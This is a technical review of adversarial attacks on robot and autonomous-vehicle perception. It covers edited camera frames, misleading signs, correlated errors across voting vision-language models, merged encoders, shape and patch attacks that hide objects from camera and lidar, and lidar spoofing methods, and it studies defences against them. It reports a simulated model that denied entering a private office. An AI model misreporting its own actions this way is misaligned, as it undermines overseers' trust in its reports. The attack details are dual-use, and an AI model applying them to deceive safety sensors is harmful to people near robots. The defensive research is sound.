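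Real edits are unlikely to be this perfect. The apple might have the wrong shadow, or appear in slightly different places in the three camera views. A model that looked for such inconsistencies could sometimes detect the edit, and some models may be better at it than others. A camera the attacker did not control, or a sensor that does not use the video stream, such as lidar, would be more useful.

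### What the attacker needs to change the video

The researchers changed the frames after the cameras had captured them, so an attacker would need access to the robot's software, its network or the service that receives its images. Getting that access is harder than leaving a note on the table. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) describes forging coherent live video for several cameras as so difficult that its attack forges only the image that shows the finished task.

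In RoboSpoof, the robot's model received new images only after each action, so an attacker did not need to fake continuous video. The attacker could prepare three altered pictures while the robot waited for its next instruction. The study shows that this can work for people with full control of the system, but not that an outsider could get that control or make convincing changes quickly enough in an unfamiliar home.

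Digital signatures can make the attack harder, depending on where the system adds them. *Seeing is Not Believing* explains that SROS 2, the security layer of a widely used robot operating system, authenticates data only after a program publishes it to the rest of the robot. Malicious software can therefore change an image before that point and get the false version authenticated. The paper proposes a secure chip at the sensor that signs each image at capture and includes a counter so that an attacker cannot replay an old one.

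With this protection, RoboSpoof's altered images would fail the signature check before reaching any model, which would help more against this attack than adding a sixth model. But a signature shows only that an image came from the camera. The camera would still sign an image of a bleach bottle with a false label, or one taken through a smeared lens.

### Acting without a clear view

The blurred images contained less information but no false objects, so this failure has a different remedy. The models could have reported that they could not identify what was in front of the gripper, but four of the five almost always continued.

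The trials by Sun and colleagues suggest why. In 69 trials, a model refused to stab the doll before the robot had moved, and in 35 of these the model refused because the doll might be a real infant. That doubt depended on the model seeing something that looked like a baby. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as human-shaped, even in clear images, and refused none of its doll trials. Blur can remove the visual cue that would have raised this doubt, and the models did not treat an unidentified object as a reason to stop.

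In Sun and colleagues' trials, only 12 of the models' 214 safety refusals came after the robot had started, usually when a wrist camera showed the object up close. In 11 of those 12 cases, the evidence for refusing was already legible in the first image. A robot that starts with a blurred view therefore can't rely on its model to refuse once the view improves.

Robocurve's researchers recommend safeguards that make the model stop when it has too little information, even if the user tells it to continue. Ordinary software could do part of this by measuring the sharpness of every image and pausing the robot when it falls below a set level. That check would not depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty. Another rule could require the model to name an object before the robot touches it or moves a knife towards it.

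Such a rule matters for safety constraints as well as refusals. Brunke and colleagues' robot would still label a blurred laptop, possibly incorrectly. If the program could return "unknown" when no label fitted well, the robot could apply a strict default, such as keeping liquids away from that object until it had a better view.

A robot that stops too readily will be of little use, because dirty lenses and poor lighting are common. An attacker could also stop it by smearing grease on a lens, although RoboSpoof blurred all three cameras and a smear on one would leave the other two clear. The stopping rule would not protect against the altered images, which gave the models a clear view of the wrong object.

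### Using another model as a safety monitor

A designer could leave one model in control and use a second to monitor the same video for danger. *EgoSafetyBench* (2026) tested ten vision-language models in this role. Its 1,200 videos show scenes from a robot's viewpoint, with labels for every half-second. Many come in pairs that differ in only one visible detail, so a model has to detect that detail to judge both correctly.

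The models reliably recognised that a video contained a hazard, but often failed to identify when it was present. They had most trouble when the danger depended on context. A robot needs the timing too, because a warning that comes after a cup has passed over a laptop is too late.

A sign, sticker or label appeared in 400 of the scenarios, in a truthful and a misleading version. Misleading text made all ten models worse. The most vulnerable missed up to a third of the hazards, while the more resistant ones intervened too often in safe scenes. Comparisons with closely matched scenes showed that much of this apparent resistance came from raising alarms indiscriminately. For example, a monitor that raised an alarm in 90% of all scenes, safe or not, would catch 90% of the hazards without being able to tell them from safe scenes. A designer choosing a second model should therefore test it on harmless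 scenes as well as attacks.

Any two of these models could therefore have both missed at most about a third of the hazards. In RoboSpoof's stabbing and drink tasks, by contrast, all five models went ahead in every trial with altered images. The two experiments measured different decisions, but there is a clear reason to expect more protection against misleading signs. A sign leaves the real hazard in the picture, where a monitor can still find it, whereas RoboSpoof's edits removed the hazard or its warning label.

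### Errors without an attacker

Consulting several models also helps less when they already miss the same hazards in clear, unaltered images. Across Sun and colleagues' six models, the real robot refused in only 8 of 254 trials where it had to heat the can of compressed air or put a lithium power bank in water, and in none of the 120 trials where it had to put a screwdriver into a toaster. A second model from these six would therefore seldom have rejected these tasks.

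Some of these failures happened even though the model saw correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 of 22 trials with gripper control, but still tried to pour the two chemicals together in 18 of those 21. A model that supplies a robot's safety constraints therefore has to infer what could go wrong as well as label objects correctly.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found a similar gap in simulation. They tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, with no attacker. The models almost always behaved well when given text descriptions of the situations, but often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. In one scenario, Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs of another, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private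 office, although it knew or suspected that it had. A robot's own account of what it did is therefore weak evidence for a safety check. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these are not rates to expect in ordinary use.

How a system queries models about danger may matter as much as how many it queries. In a simulated version of their experiment, Sun and colleagues gave seven models a list of the objects on the table. When the models only had to describe their plans in text, they refused to heat the can in 51 of 70 trials, to put the screwdriver in the toaster in 53, and to put the power bank in water in 68. When the same models controlled the robot with the same list, they refused none of these tasks. Brunke and colleagues' system requests safety constraints in a separate text query before the robot moves, which may avoid some of this problem. Neither RoboSpoof nor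 Sun and colleagues tested that arrangement, because both measured whether a model refused a command, not which constraints it would have given a safety filter.

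## Seventeen models voting, and several image encoders under attack

RoboSpoof's altered images removed the evidence of danger, so consulting more models could not have helped. In other attacks, the image still contains the evidence for the right answer, and one model may answer correctly when another does not. Whether a vote corrects the error then depends on how often the models are wrong on the same images.

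### How 17 models can count as three

Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, asked 17 vision-language models from eight families the same questions about ordinary photographs. A family is a series of models with a common architecture and much common training, such as the five versions of Qwen2.5-VL in the test. Bugaud scored every answer and calculated the correlation between each pair of models' scores. A correlation of 1 means two models do well and badly on exactly the same questions, and 0 means one model's results don't help predict the other's. On a set of 20,001 general questions called VQAv2, the average correlation was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families.

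To reduce these correlations to one number, Bugaud used the participation ratio. For M models, where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between models i and j, it equals

n = M² / Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ².

The sum includes each model's correlation with itself, which is 1. If the models are otherwise uncorrelated, only those M terms remain and n equals M. If they are identical, every term is 1 and n equals 1. For the 17 models, the sum is about 100, so n is about 17²/100, or 2.9. The exact figure was 2.86, and on two other sets of questions it was 3.59 and 2.49.

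Bugaud attributes the low numbers to model families, but families seem to explain only a small part of them. If every pair of models had the between-family correlation of 0.53, the formula would still give only about 3.1. Some of the correlation must also come from the questions, since an unclear photograph or an ambiguous question lowers every model's score.

The number also depends on the formula. *Odds Law* (2026) uses another common one,

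n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ),

where γ is the average correlation between voters. As n grows, this approaches 1/γ, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a thousand voters are worth only about ten independent ones. By this formula, Bugaud's 17 models would count as fewer than two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied it to nine language models that judged 1,000 items and got 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

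An effective number of three describes how much a vote evens out the models' ordinary errors, which for these 17 models was not much. It therefore does not mean that an attacker has to mislead three models.

### When the majority outvotes the best model

Bugaud's main vote gives each model a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its accuracy, so a model that is right 86% of the time counts about four times as much as one that is right 60% of the time. Even so, the vote was only slightly better than the best single model on VQAv2, and slightly worse on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations:

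| Questions | Effective voters | Best single model | Weighted vote | Vote by family | Majority wrong, best model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general) | 2.86 | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.6% | 2.5% of questions |
| TextVQA (reading text in pictures) | 3.59 | 82.9% | 85.9% | 85.3% | 1.5% |
| GQA (objects and relations) | 2.49 | 64.3% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 6.5% |

Bugaud calls the questions in the last column misleading. The weighted vote scored zero on them by definition, while the best model scored 79% on those from VQAv2. On another 7.1% of VQAv2 questions, the best model was wrong but at least one other model was right, and the vote scored 31% on these. Compared with the best model, the vote therefore lost about 2.0 points on the misleading questions and gained about 2.2 on the second group, so the total hardly changed.

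The two kinds of question may not matter equally for a robot. Suppose the best model detects the laptop under the cup's path and the others miss it. A majority vote would then remove a safety constraint that the robot would have had with the best model alone.

Voting by family reduces this problem. A weighted vote within each family picks one answer, and the eight families then vote, each weighted by its accuracy. Five Qwen2.5-VL models that make the same mistake therefore cast one vote instead of five. This raised the score on the misleading questions from zero to between 18% and 26%. Most of these questions were still answered incorrectly, so the wrong majority usually included models from several families.

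The method also gives weak families more influence, which lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the easy VQAv2 questions, where the best model and the majority had both been right. These questions make up almost half of the set, so the loss slightly outweighed the gain. A milder version roughly halves the combined weight of the five Qwen2.5-VL models and gives more weight to families with a strong member. It beat the ordinary weighted vote on all three sets, but only by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

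The best method trained a small classifier to choose among the candidate answers, using features such as how many models and families supported each one. It gained 2.4 points on GQA and 0.6 to 0.7 on the other two datasets. To use this method, a robot's designer would need a large collection of scenes for which the right safety constraints are already known.

Choosing the models well may be simpler than changing the voting method. Eight models, the best from each family, scored 86.6% on VQAv2, almost the same as all 17. Bugaud also grouped the models by their errors alone, and the groups partly matched the model families. A designer could use the same method to find out which commercial models tend to fail together, even when their encoders are secret.

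### Agreement on the same wrong answer

The correlations show that models fail on the same questions, but they can give different wrong answers. If one model labels the laptop "book" and another labels it "tray", the robot can detect the disagreement and stop, but it can't do this if both label it "book".

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to text-only multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

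Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or were both more accurate. In the set of 71 models, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more than two average models. In the larger set, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, less than a shared company (about 7) or a shared architecture (about 8).

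Kim and colleagues establish this pattern but do not test its cause. They suggest it may arise because different models represent information in similar ways, as other research has found. The questions could also be the cause. An accurate model gets few easy questions wrong, so a larger share of its remaining errors may come from questions with one very plausible wrong option or an incorrect official answer.

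Models from different companies are also not always independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

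### From ordinary errors to attacks

Bugaud measured ordinary errors, as did Kim and colleagues, on pictures and questions that nobody had altered to mislead the models. Their correlations therefore can't be used as joint success rates for an attack. All 17 of Bugaud's models failed together on only 1.1% of VQAv2 questions, but an attacker looks for a change that would make an ordinary scene one of those rare cases.

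*Odds Law* gives a way to express this. Let S stand for everything about a situation that affects all the voters, and p(S) for the chance that any one of them is right in that situation. As the number of voters grows,

P(majority wrong) → P(p(S) < ½).

Adding voters eventually makes the majority right if p(S) stays above one half, but it makes a wrong majority more certain if p(S) is below one half. An attack on a group of models succeeds if it pushes p(S) below one half. RoboSpoof's altered images did so for all five models, whereas attacks designed to cause false alarms in one guard model hardly affected the others.

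A designer can therefore use ordinary errors to help rule out models that are obviously too similar, but has to attack the remaining models to find out whether they resist the same attack.

### Two encoders inside one model

Some models already contain more than one image encoder, including OpenVLA, the robot model in Pang and colleagues' patch experiments. If an attack misleads one encoder, another might still supply the correct information.

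Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, tested this with two models, one combining DINOv2 with CLIP and the other combining DINOv2 with SigLIP. They altered DINOv2's copy of the picture by up to 8 brightness steps and gave the other encoder the original. They scored the models' captions with CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people and can exceed 100. The strongest attack reduced the score from 113.8 to 6.0 for the model with CLIP, and from 125.9 to 25.2 for the model with SigLIP.

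The result is informative because the model's captions were mostly wrong even though the second encoder had a clean picture. However, an attacker who alters the scene can't normally show two encoders different pictures.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* covers the more realistic case, in which every encoder receives the same altered picture. The researchers built versions of LLaVA with one or two encoders. AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H are large encoders whose developers trained them on adversarial images, and FARE is a version of CLIP retrained to resist such images. The attack had full access to each model and could change a pixel by at most 4 brightness steps:

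| Image encoders in the model | Caption score, original pictures | Caption score, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 61.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 93.2 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 64.8 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 94.4 |

In each pair, the merged model was about as robust as its weaker encoder would have been alone. Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G improved captions of ordinary pictures but removed most of the robustness. The same figures had already appeared in *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), so the two papers count as one experiment.

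The scores on the original pictures suggest a reason. The model with both AdvXL-G and CLIP did almost as well as the one with CLIP alone, so its language model probably relied mainly on CLIP's output, which carries more detail about ordinary pictures. Nothing in its training taught it to ignore CLIP when the two encoders' outputs conflicted.

### Why separate models behave differently

A merged model calculates L(f₁(x), f₂(x)), where f₁ and f₂ are the encoders, x is the picture, and L is the language model that receives both encoders' output. The attacker can change f₁(x) by a large amount, and nothing limits how much that change affects L. In a vote, each model first turns the picture into its own answer, so a misled model has only one vote, however extreme the numbers inside it become.

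In the same study's transfer tests, images made against the CLIP version of LLaVA, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps, reduced that model's caption score to 2.0. The AdvXL-G version still scored 109.8 on the same images, almost as much as on unaltered pictures. The two models would have described these pictures very differently, and a robot running both could have used the disagreement as a reason to stop.

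An attacker who knew about both models would optimise one image against the two together, but this would not make the attack on AdvXL-G any stronger than attacking it alone. When the researchers attacked the AdvXL-G version alone, it still scored 76.8 with changes of 4 steps and 46.6 with 8, although this attack was stronger than the one in the table above. As a separate model, AdvXL-G keeps the resistance that it lost when the researchers merged it with CLIP.

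The AdvXL-G version is more resistant but worse at reading text. It correctly answered only 24% of questions about text in pictures, compared with 44% for the CLIP version. It would be a poor choice as a robot's only model, since it might not read a warning label, but it could be useful as a second one.

### Voting among models that are already robust

The case for voting rests partly on an older experiment with small image classifiers. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, used CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. They started with methods that other groups had developed for training classifiers to resist adversarial images. They then attacked combinations of three such classifiers with full access to all of them, allowing changes of about 8 brightness steps:

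| Combination | Accuracy under attack | Best single model available |
|---|---|---|
| Three training methods, scores added together | 51.9% | 54.9% |
| The same three methods, majority vote | 57.3% | 54.9% |
| One training method used three times, majority vote | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| Best three of seven methods, majority vote | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| Best three after removing the most robust method | 59.2% | 54.9% |

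Adding the classifiers' scores made the group less robust than its best member, for much the same reason that merging encoders did. On images made to attack the summed score, two of the classifiers were still right about 66% of the time. The third was right only 49% of the time, and its wrong scores were so confident that they often decided the total, whereas a majority vote ignored confidence.

Attacking the classifiers' vote is harder than attacking the sum of their scores, because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the vote count unchanged and so gives the attacker no gradient to follow. Earlier researchers attacked the summed scores and hoped the vote would change too. Devvrit and colleagues developed a more direct method. At each step, it finds the classifiers that are still right, picks the least confident one and adjusts the image against it, repeating until the majority is wrong.

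A strong attack on the summed scores of the three different classifiers reduced accuracy to 65.2%. The same attack aimed at the least confident classifier reduced it to 57.3%, so testing only the older method of attacking summed scores would have overestimated the protection by about eight points. Devvrit and colleagues also note that later attacks had broken three earlier ensemble defences, including one that used voting.

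A vote among robust and varied classifiers therefore still helped against an attack designed for it, but it beat the best single model by only about 2 to 4 percentage points. The attacker needed to mislead just two of the three classifiers, and the best vote was still wrong on 40% of the attacked pictures.

A robot's designer may find their method for choosing the classifiers more useful than the accuracy figures. They made adversarial images on each of the seven classifiers separately, then counted how often each possible group of three classified those images correctly by majority vote. This took seven attacks, whereas attacking every group would have taken 35. The resulting ranking agreed moderately well with the groups' actual robustness, and the most robust group was always among the top three. A designer could do the same with vision-language models, using M-Attack's images.

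*PDA* (2026) describes a voting defence that uses a single model, asking it about the same picture in several different ways and combining the answers by agreement. Under a standard attack with full access to the model, the defence raised accuracy from 25% to 57% on one set of pictures and from 45% to 75% on another. When the attack also took the varied questions into account, accuracy with the defence was still at least 53% on the first set and 70% on the second.

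This works because an image optimised for one question may not mislead the model on another. M-Attack targets the image encoders, so it does not depend on any particular question. Varying the questions would probably help less against it, because the language model would receive the same misleading numbers from the encoder each time.

### Checking a description by drawing it

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, use additional models to detect an attack instead of outvoting it. The vision-language model describes the picture, and an image generator draws a new picture from the description. Several image encoders then compare the two. If f₁ to fₙ are the encoders, x is the original picture and x′ the new one, the score is

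S = (1/n) Σₖ cos(fₖ(x), fₖ(x′)).

If an attack makes the model describe a laptop as a book, the generator draws a book, and the score S should be low. The system raises an alarm when S falls below a threshold. A later version makes the check harder to predict by choosing the generator and encoders at random and adding a little noise to the encoders' parameters each time.

In tests on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, where guessing would give 50%, the random version classified 67% to 99% of pictures correctly, depending on the model and the attack. Its accuracy was above 90% in most tests of models that write captions, but only 67% on MiniGPT-4, where three other detectors reached 85%. These results use the threshold that best separated clean pictures from attacked ones, which a robot's designer could choose only for attacks that were already known.

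For comparison, Fares and colleagues gave the same picture to five vision-language models and raised an alarm when their answers differed too much. This method, which is close to what a robot would do if it consulted several models, was right in only 57% to 70% of cases. The models may often describe an ordinary picture differently, which would cause false alarms, or an attack may mislead several of them at once. Fares and colleagues do not separate these causes. Comparing answers to a specific question would at least avoid differences in wording and emphasis.

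### An attacker who knows about the check

Fares and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker with full access to it. The attacker tried to make the model give a false description while keeping the similarity score high. Because a description consists of separate words, the attacker couldn't calculate how a small pixel change affected the generated picture, so the researchers trained a small network to approximate that step. The attack also averaged over the random noise and all ten encoders, since the attacker couldn't know which encoders the system would choose.

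With low or moderate noise, the detector was correct about 95% of the time with three encoders and more than 98% of the time with seven or more. With the strongest noise, its accuracy rose from 71% with one encoder to 99% with ten.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the test used only ten pairs of pictures. The detector also did better against the informed attacker than against one of the ordinary attacks on the same model, which it judged correctly about 92% of the time with ten encoders. An informed attacker can still use the ordinary attack, so a well-optimised informed attack should be at least as hard to detect. The approximation may have been too crude to guide the attack well.

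*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* includes a more recent test of randomness as a defence. Adding random noise to each picture before it reached the ordinary CLIP version of LLaVA raised the model's scores under attack from almost zero to about the level of the robust versions. The improvement remained when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies of the picture. But the researchers say the improvement does not extend to attackers who know the defence completely, and they recommend adding noise only when the attacker does not know how the picture is processed.

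Newer attacks are a further problem for MirrorCheck. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) points out that researchers often do not test such detectors against the latest methods, so it tests its own detector on M-Attack. M-Attack could be especially difficult for MirrorCheck because M-Attack's surrogates are CLIP-type encoders, as were all the encoders in MirrorCheck's informed-attacker test. Those encoders might rate an altered picture of a laptop as similar to the generated picture of a book, so the attack could pass the check without having been designed to.

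An attack on a robot could also be more selective than those in MirrorCheck's tests. If the model describes a crowded desk correctly but leaves out the laptop, the generated picture will still mostly resemble the real one, and the score may stay above the threshold. Checking each object separately would make such an omission easier to detect, but only for objects the robot has already located.

The full check took about 15 seconds per picture on one workstation graphics card, or 1.2 seconds with a faster and slightly less accurate setting. *VLMShield* (2026) reports 3.2 seconds in a separate test. A robot that queries its model once at the start of a task could wait that long. CORE keeps updating its rules as the robot moves, so the alarm would come after the robot had already acted on the wrong description.

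## Objects and signals that mislead camera and lidar together

All the models and encoders compared so far work from camera images. Lidar measures distance with laser light, so an image that misleads every camera-based model may not affect it. Researchers studying self-driving cars have found several ways to mislead both sensors, or to mislead one so that the error spreads to the combined result. The cars in these studies use object detectors instead of vision-language models, so the results are evidence about what a second kind of sensor adds, but offer little evidence about how well a vision-language model interprets a scene.

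### What lidar measures and what software infers

A lidar sends out a short laser pulse and times its return. Because the speed of light is constant, the time gives the distance, as Guesmi and Shafique (2024) explain in *Navigating Threats*, a survey of attacks on lidar:

d = ct/2.

Here c is the speed of light and t is the time between sending the pulse and receiving it. Dividing by two accounts for the pulse travelling there and back. An extra delay of one nanosecond makes a surface appear 15 centimetres farther away. The lidar repeats this measurement in many directions to build a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional positions on the surfaces around it.

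A detector has to work out which points form a car, a person or a traffic cone, because the point cloud doesn't include that information. The detector is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples.

An attacker can target either the measurement or the detector. An attack on the detector can leave the measurements correct, so the point cloud still includes an obstacle that the detector fails to report. If the attack corrupts the measurement instead, the point cloud itself is wrong, and even a perfect detector can't find a surface that the lidar didn't record.

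### One shape that hides from both sensors

An early attack on both camera and lidar changed only the shape of an object. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, observed that a change of shape alters both the camera's pixels and the lidar's point cloud. Developers had generally assumed that an attacker could not mislead both sensors at once. A sticker changes an object's colours but barely affects the point cloud, and earlier laser attacks had targeted only lidar.

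They began with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, whose surface is a mesh of small flat faces. A program placed the object in a recording of a real road and simulated what the camera and lidar would have captured. It then moved the corners of the mesh to minimise

E[c₁(S′) + c₂(S′)] + λR(S′), subject to |v′ₖ − vₖ| ≤ ε for every coordinate of every corner.

S′ is the altered shape, and c₁ and c₂ are the camera and lidar detectors' confidence that an object is there. E is the average over different positions and rotations of the object. R penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to print, and any part that would lie below the road. λ is the weight of that penalty. The limit ε was normally 2 centimetres.

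The lidar detectors made this calculation difficult because, to save time, they divide space into cells and work with summaries such as the number of points in each cell. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a small change of shape usually leaves the count unchanged and there is no gradient to follow. Cao and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with a smooth approximation. Their attack then succeeded much more often than a search method that did not use gradients, which succeeded in 9% of scenes, or random dents of similar size, which succeeded in 8%.

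The tests used two lidar detectors from Baidu's driving software Apollo and two camera detectors, one from Apollo and one from the open system Autoware. In each of 100 road scenes, an attack succeeded only if the lidar detector and the camera detector paired with it both missed the object. Both missed traffic cones and benches in every scene, and a child-sized toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the pair. No rule for combining the two detectors' outputs could have recovered the missed objects, because neither detector had reported them.

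The attacker needed full knowledge of both detectors, and camera and lidar recordings of the chosen road. Toy cars made for one pair of detectors also misled other pairs in about 75% of cases on average. But the four pairs were combinations of the same four detectors, so two-thirds of these transfer tests kept either the camera or the lidar detector unchanged. The success rate would probably be lower on an unfamiliar system.

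### What the printed objects showed

Cao and colleagues printed a full-size altered cube, 75 centimetres wide, and recorded it with a lidar mounted on a car. The detector found the cube in one of 108 frames, whereas it found an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. They then lost access to the car, so this test did not include a camera.

Researchers tested both sensors on a small model road with a traffic cone printed at less than a sixth of its real size. The lidar and a phone camera recorded the cone at 20 positions, and the software scaled the lidar points up to full size. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 positions, while the system detected an ordinary cone at 19. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary one in all 100.

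The lidar in these tests still measured the object's surface. The points were within a few centimetres of those from an ordinary cone, but the detector did not recognise them as an obstacle. Software that stops for any solid group of points in its path would not need to recognise a cone.

Defences within the detectors helped less. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without making ordinary cones harder to detect. Retraining one camera detector on altered benches reduced the success rate to 69%. Cao and colleagues did not redesign the attack to counter either defence, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

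The detectors came from Apollo versions 2.5 and 5.5, so the rates may not apply to current software. Apollo and Autoware ran separate detectors for each sensor and combined their outputs with fixed rules. The study did not test neural networks that merge camera and lidar data before detecting objects. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) attacked such a network by putting an altered object on a vehicle's roof. Some of the resulting errors were false detections far from the object. These were hard to remove through defensive training because the network sometimes matched image pixels to the wrong lidar points.

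### When changing only the camera image is enough

Later work found that an attacker may not have to mislead both sensors. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six networks that combine camera and lidar data, without changing the lidar data. They optimised two kinds of printed patch. One, 2 by 2.5 metres, lay on the road 7 metres ahead and was meant to hide everything nearby. The other, 1 metre square, was attached to the back of the vehicle it was meant to hide.

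The table gives results without and with each patch. Detection accuracy is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the network finds more of the right objects with fewer false alarms. The vehicle score is the network's confidence that the targeted vehicle is present, and the network reports a vehicle only if the score is at least 0.3.

| Network | Detection accuracy, patch on the road | Vehicle score, patch on the vehicle |
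|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The often-quoted fall from 0.824 to 0.353 is the worst result among the six networks that combine camera and lidar, and the patch on the road did not affect four of them. The patch on the vehicle worked against all six, lowering their average scores to well below the reporting threshold. The camera-only network's score fell to 0.095, while the six combined networks averaged 0.156, so the correct lidar data gave the targeted vehicle little protection.

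Cheng and colleagues explain the spread of the error with a simplified network. Let a₁ and a₂ be numbers computed from the image and b₁ to b₃ numbers computed from the lidar data. The network mixes them into new numbers

cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃b₁ + wᵢ₄b₂ + wᵢ₅b₃,

where the weights w come from training. If the patch changes a₁ by Δ, every cᵢ changes by wᵢ₁Δ. The later layers receive only these mixed numbers, so they can't easily set aside the camera's contribution and keep the lidar's.

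Training doesn't necessarily prevent this. Camera and lidar nearly always agree in the ordinary recordings used for training, so the network learns little about handling conflicts between them. The lidar data contained most of the information the networks needed. On a standard benchmark, a lidar-only version of BEVFusion-PKU scored 0.649, compared with 0.679 for the combined version and 0.227 for a camera-only one. The combined network still depended on the camera enough for a patch to hide objects that the lidar had measured. LLaVA models with two image encoders failed in a similar way, with the merged model about as weak as its weaker encoder.

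The design of the image network also mattered. Both networks that failed with the patch on the road used a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, which works more locally, the vulnerable areas shrank towards the objects. Using a convolutional network might therefore protect against a patch on the floor, but not one on the object.

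For a physical test, the researchers printed the road patch, photographed three people near it, and replaced the front-camera images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs. The lidar data came from the original recording, in which other people had stood in similar places. The average detection score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that the pattern works when printed, but not that a moving car with both sensors would miss the people. In another test, a larger road patch lost nearly all its effect at 10 metres.

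If each sensor has its own detector, a camera patch directly affects only the camera's result. The system's final result then depends on how much weight it gives each sensor. Cheng and colleagues point out that a disagreement between the sensors could raise an alarm, but the system would still have to decide which one to trust.

### False points in the lidar data

Lidar spoofing changes the measurement itself. The attacker uses a light sensor to detect the lidar's pulses and a laser to send false ones back. The lidar calculates distance from each pulse's arrival time, so the attacker can move the false points nearer or farther by changing the delay.

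Combining lidar with a camera stops simple versions of this attack. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) simulated up to 200 false lidar points where the camera showed no object. Three of the four camera-lidar detectors accepted the false object less than 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNET, was more easily misled, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

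Their frustum attack avoids the disagreement by putting the false points in line with a real object. A single camera shows the direction of a car but does not measure its distance directly. The car's outline in the image corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region of space, the frustum, that widens with distance. False points anywhere in that region are consistent with the image, so the detector may place the car at their distance. In one example, 20 false points placed 7 metres behind a car outweighed the 238 real points on it, and the detector reported the wrong distance.

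In simulations on road recordings, an attacker could use nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away to create a false object on all seven detectors tested. About half the cars at 35 metres could be hidden from every detector except EPNET. Both figures count a car as vulnerable if at least one combination of distance and number of points worked. An attacker with only one attempt would succeed less often, although random clusters of points worked about as well as carefully shaped ones.

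The attacker doesn't need to know the detector or affect the camera, but the laser must have a clear line of sight to the lidar and a position roughly in line with a real object, such as on another vehicle in the same lane. Hallyburton and colleagues tested the equipment on a Velodyne VLP-16 lidar and moved the false points towards and away from a real car. They did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the laser and the target car moving.

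A defence against false objects can remove real ones. A program called CARLO rejects a detected object if many laser pulses seem to have passed through it, because a solid car would block them. An attacker can add false lidar points behind a real car so that CARLO rejects the car. This worked in more than 40% of simulated attempts on cars 50 metres away. In a robot that uses this kind of check, false points could remove a real safety constraint instead of adding a false one.

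Lidar errors can also spread through a merged network, so the network can be vulnerable through either sensor. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, hid a car from a combined detector by adding a limited number of lidar points above the car, without changing the image. The review *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) likewise traces missed objects to lidar spoofing in systems that rely mainly on lidar.

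### Newer lidars, mirrors and the robot's own position

The VLP-16 dates from 2016 and fires in a regular pattern, which helps an attacker time the false pulses. Guesmi and Shafique's comparison of lidars shows that most newer models vary the timing of their pulses. Some lidars also give their pulses a recognisable signature so that they can reject pulses without it. Success rates measured on the VLP-16 therefore may not hold for current lidars.

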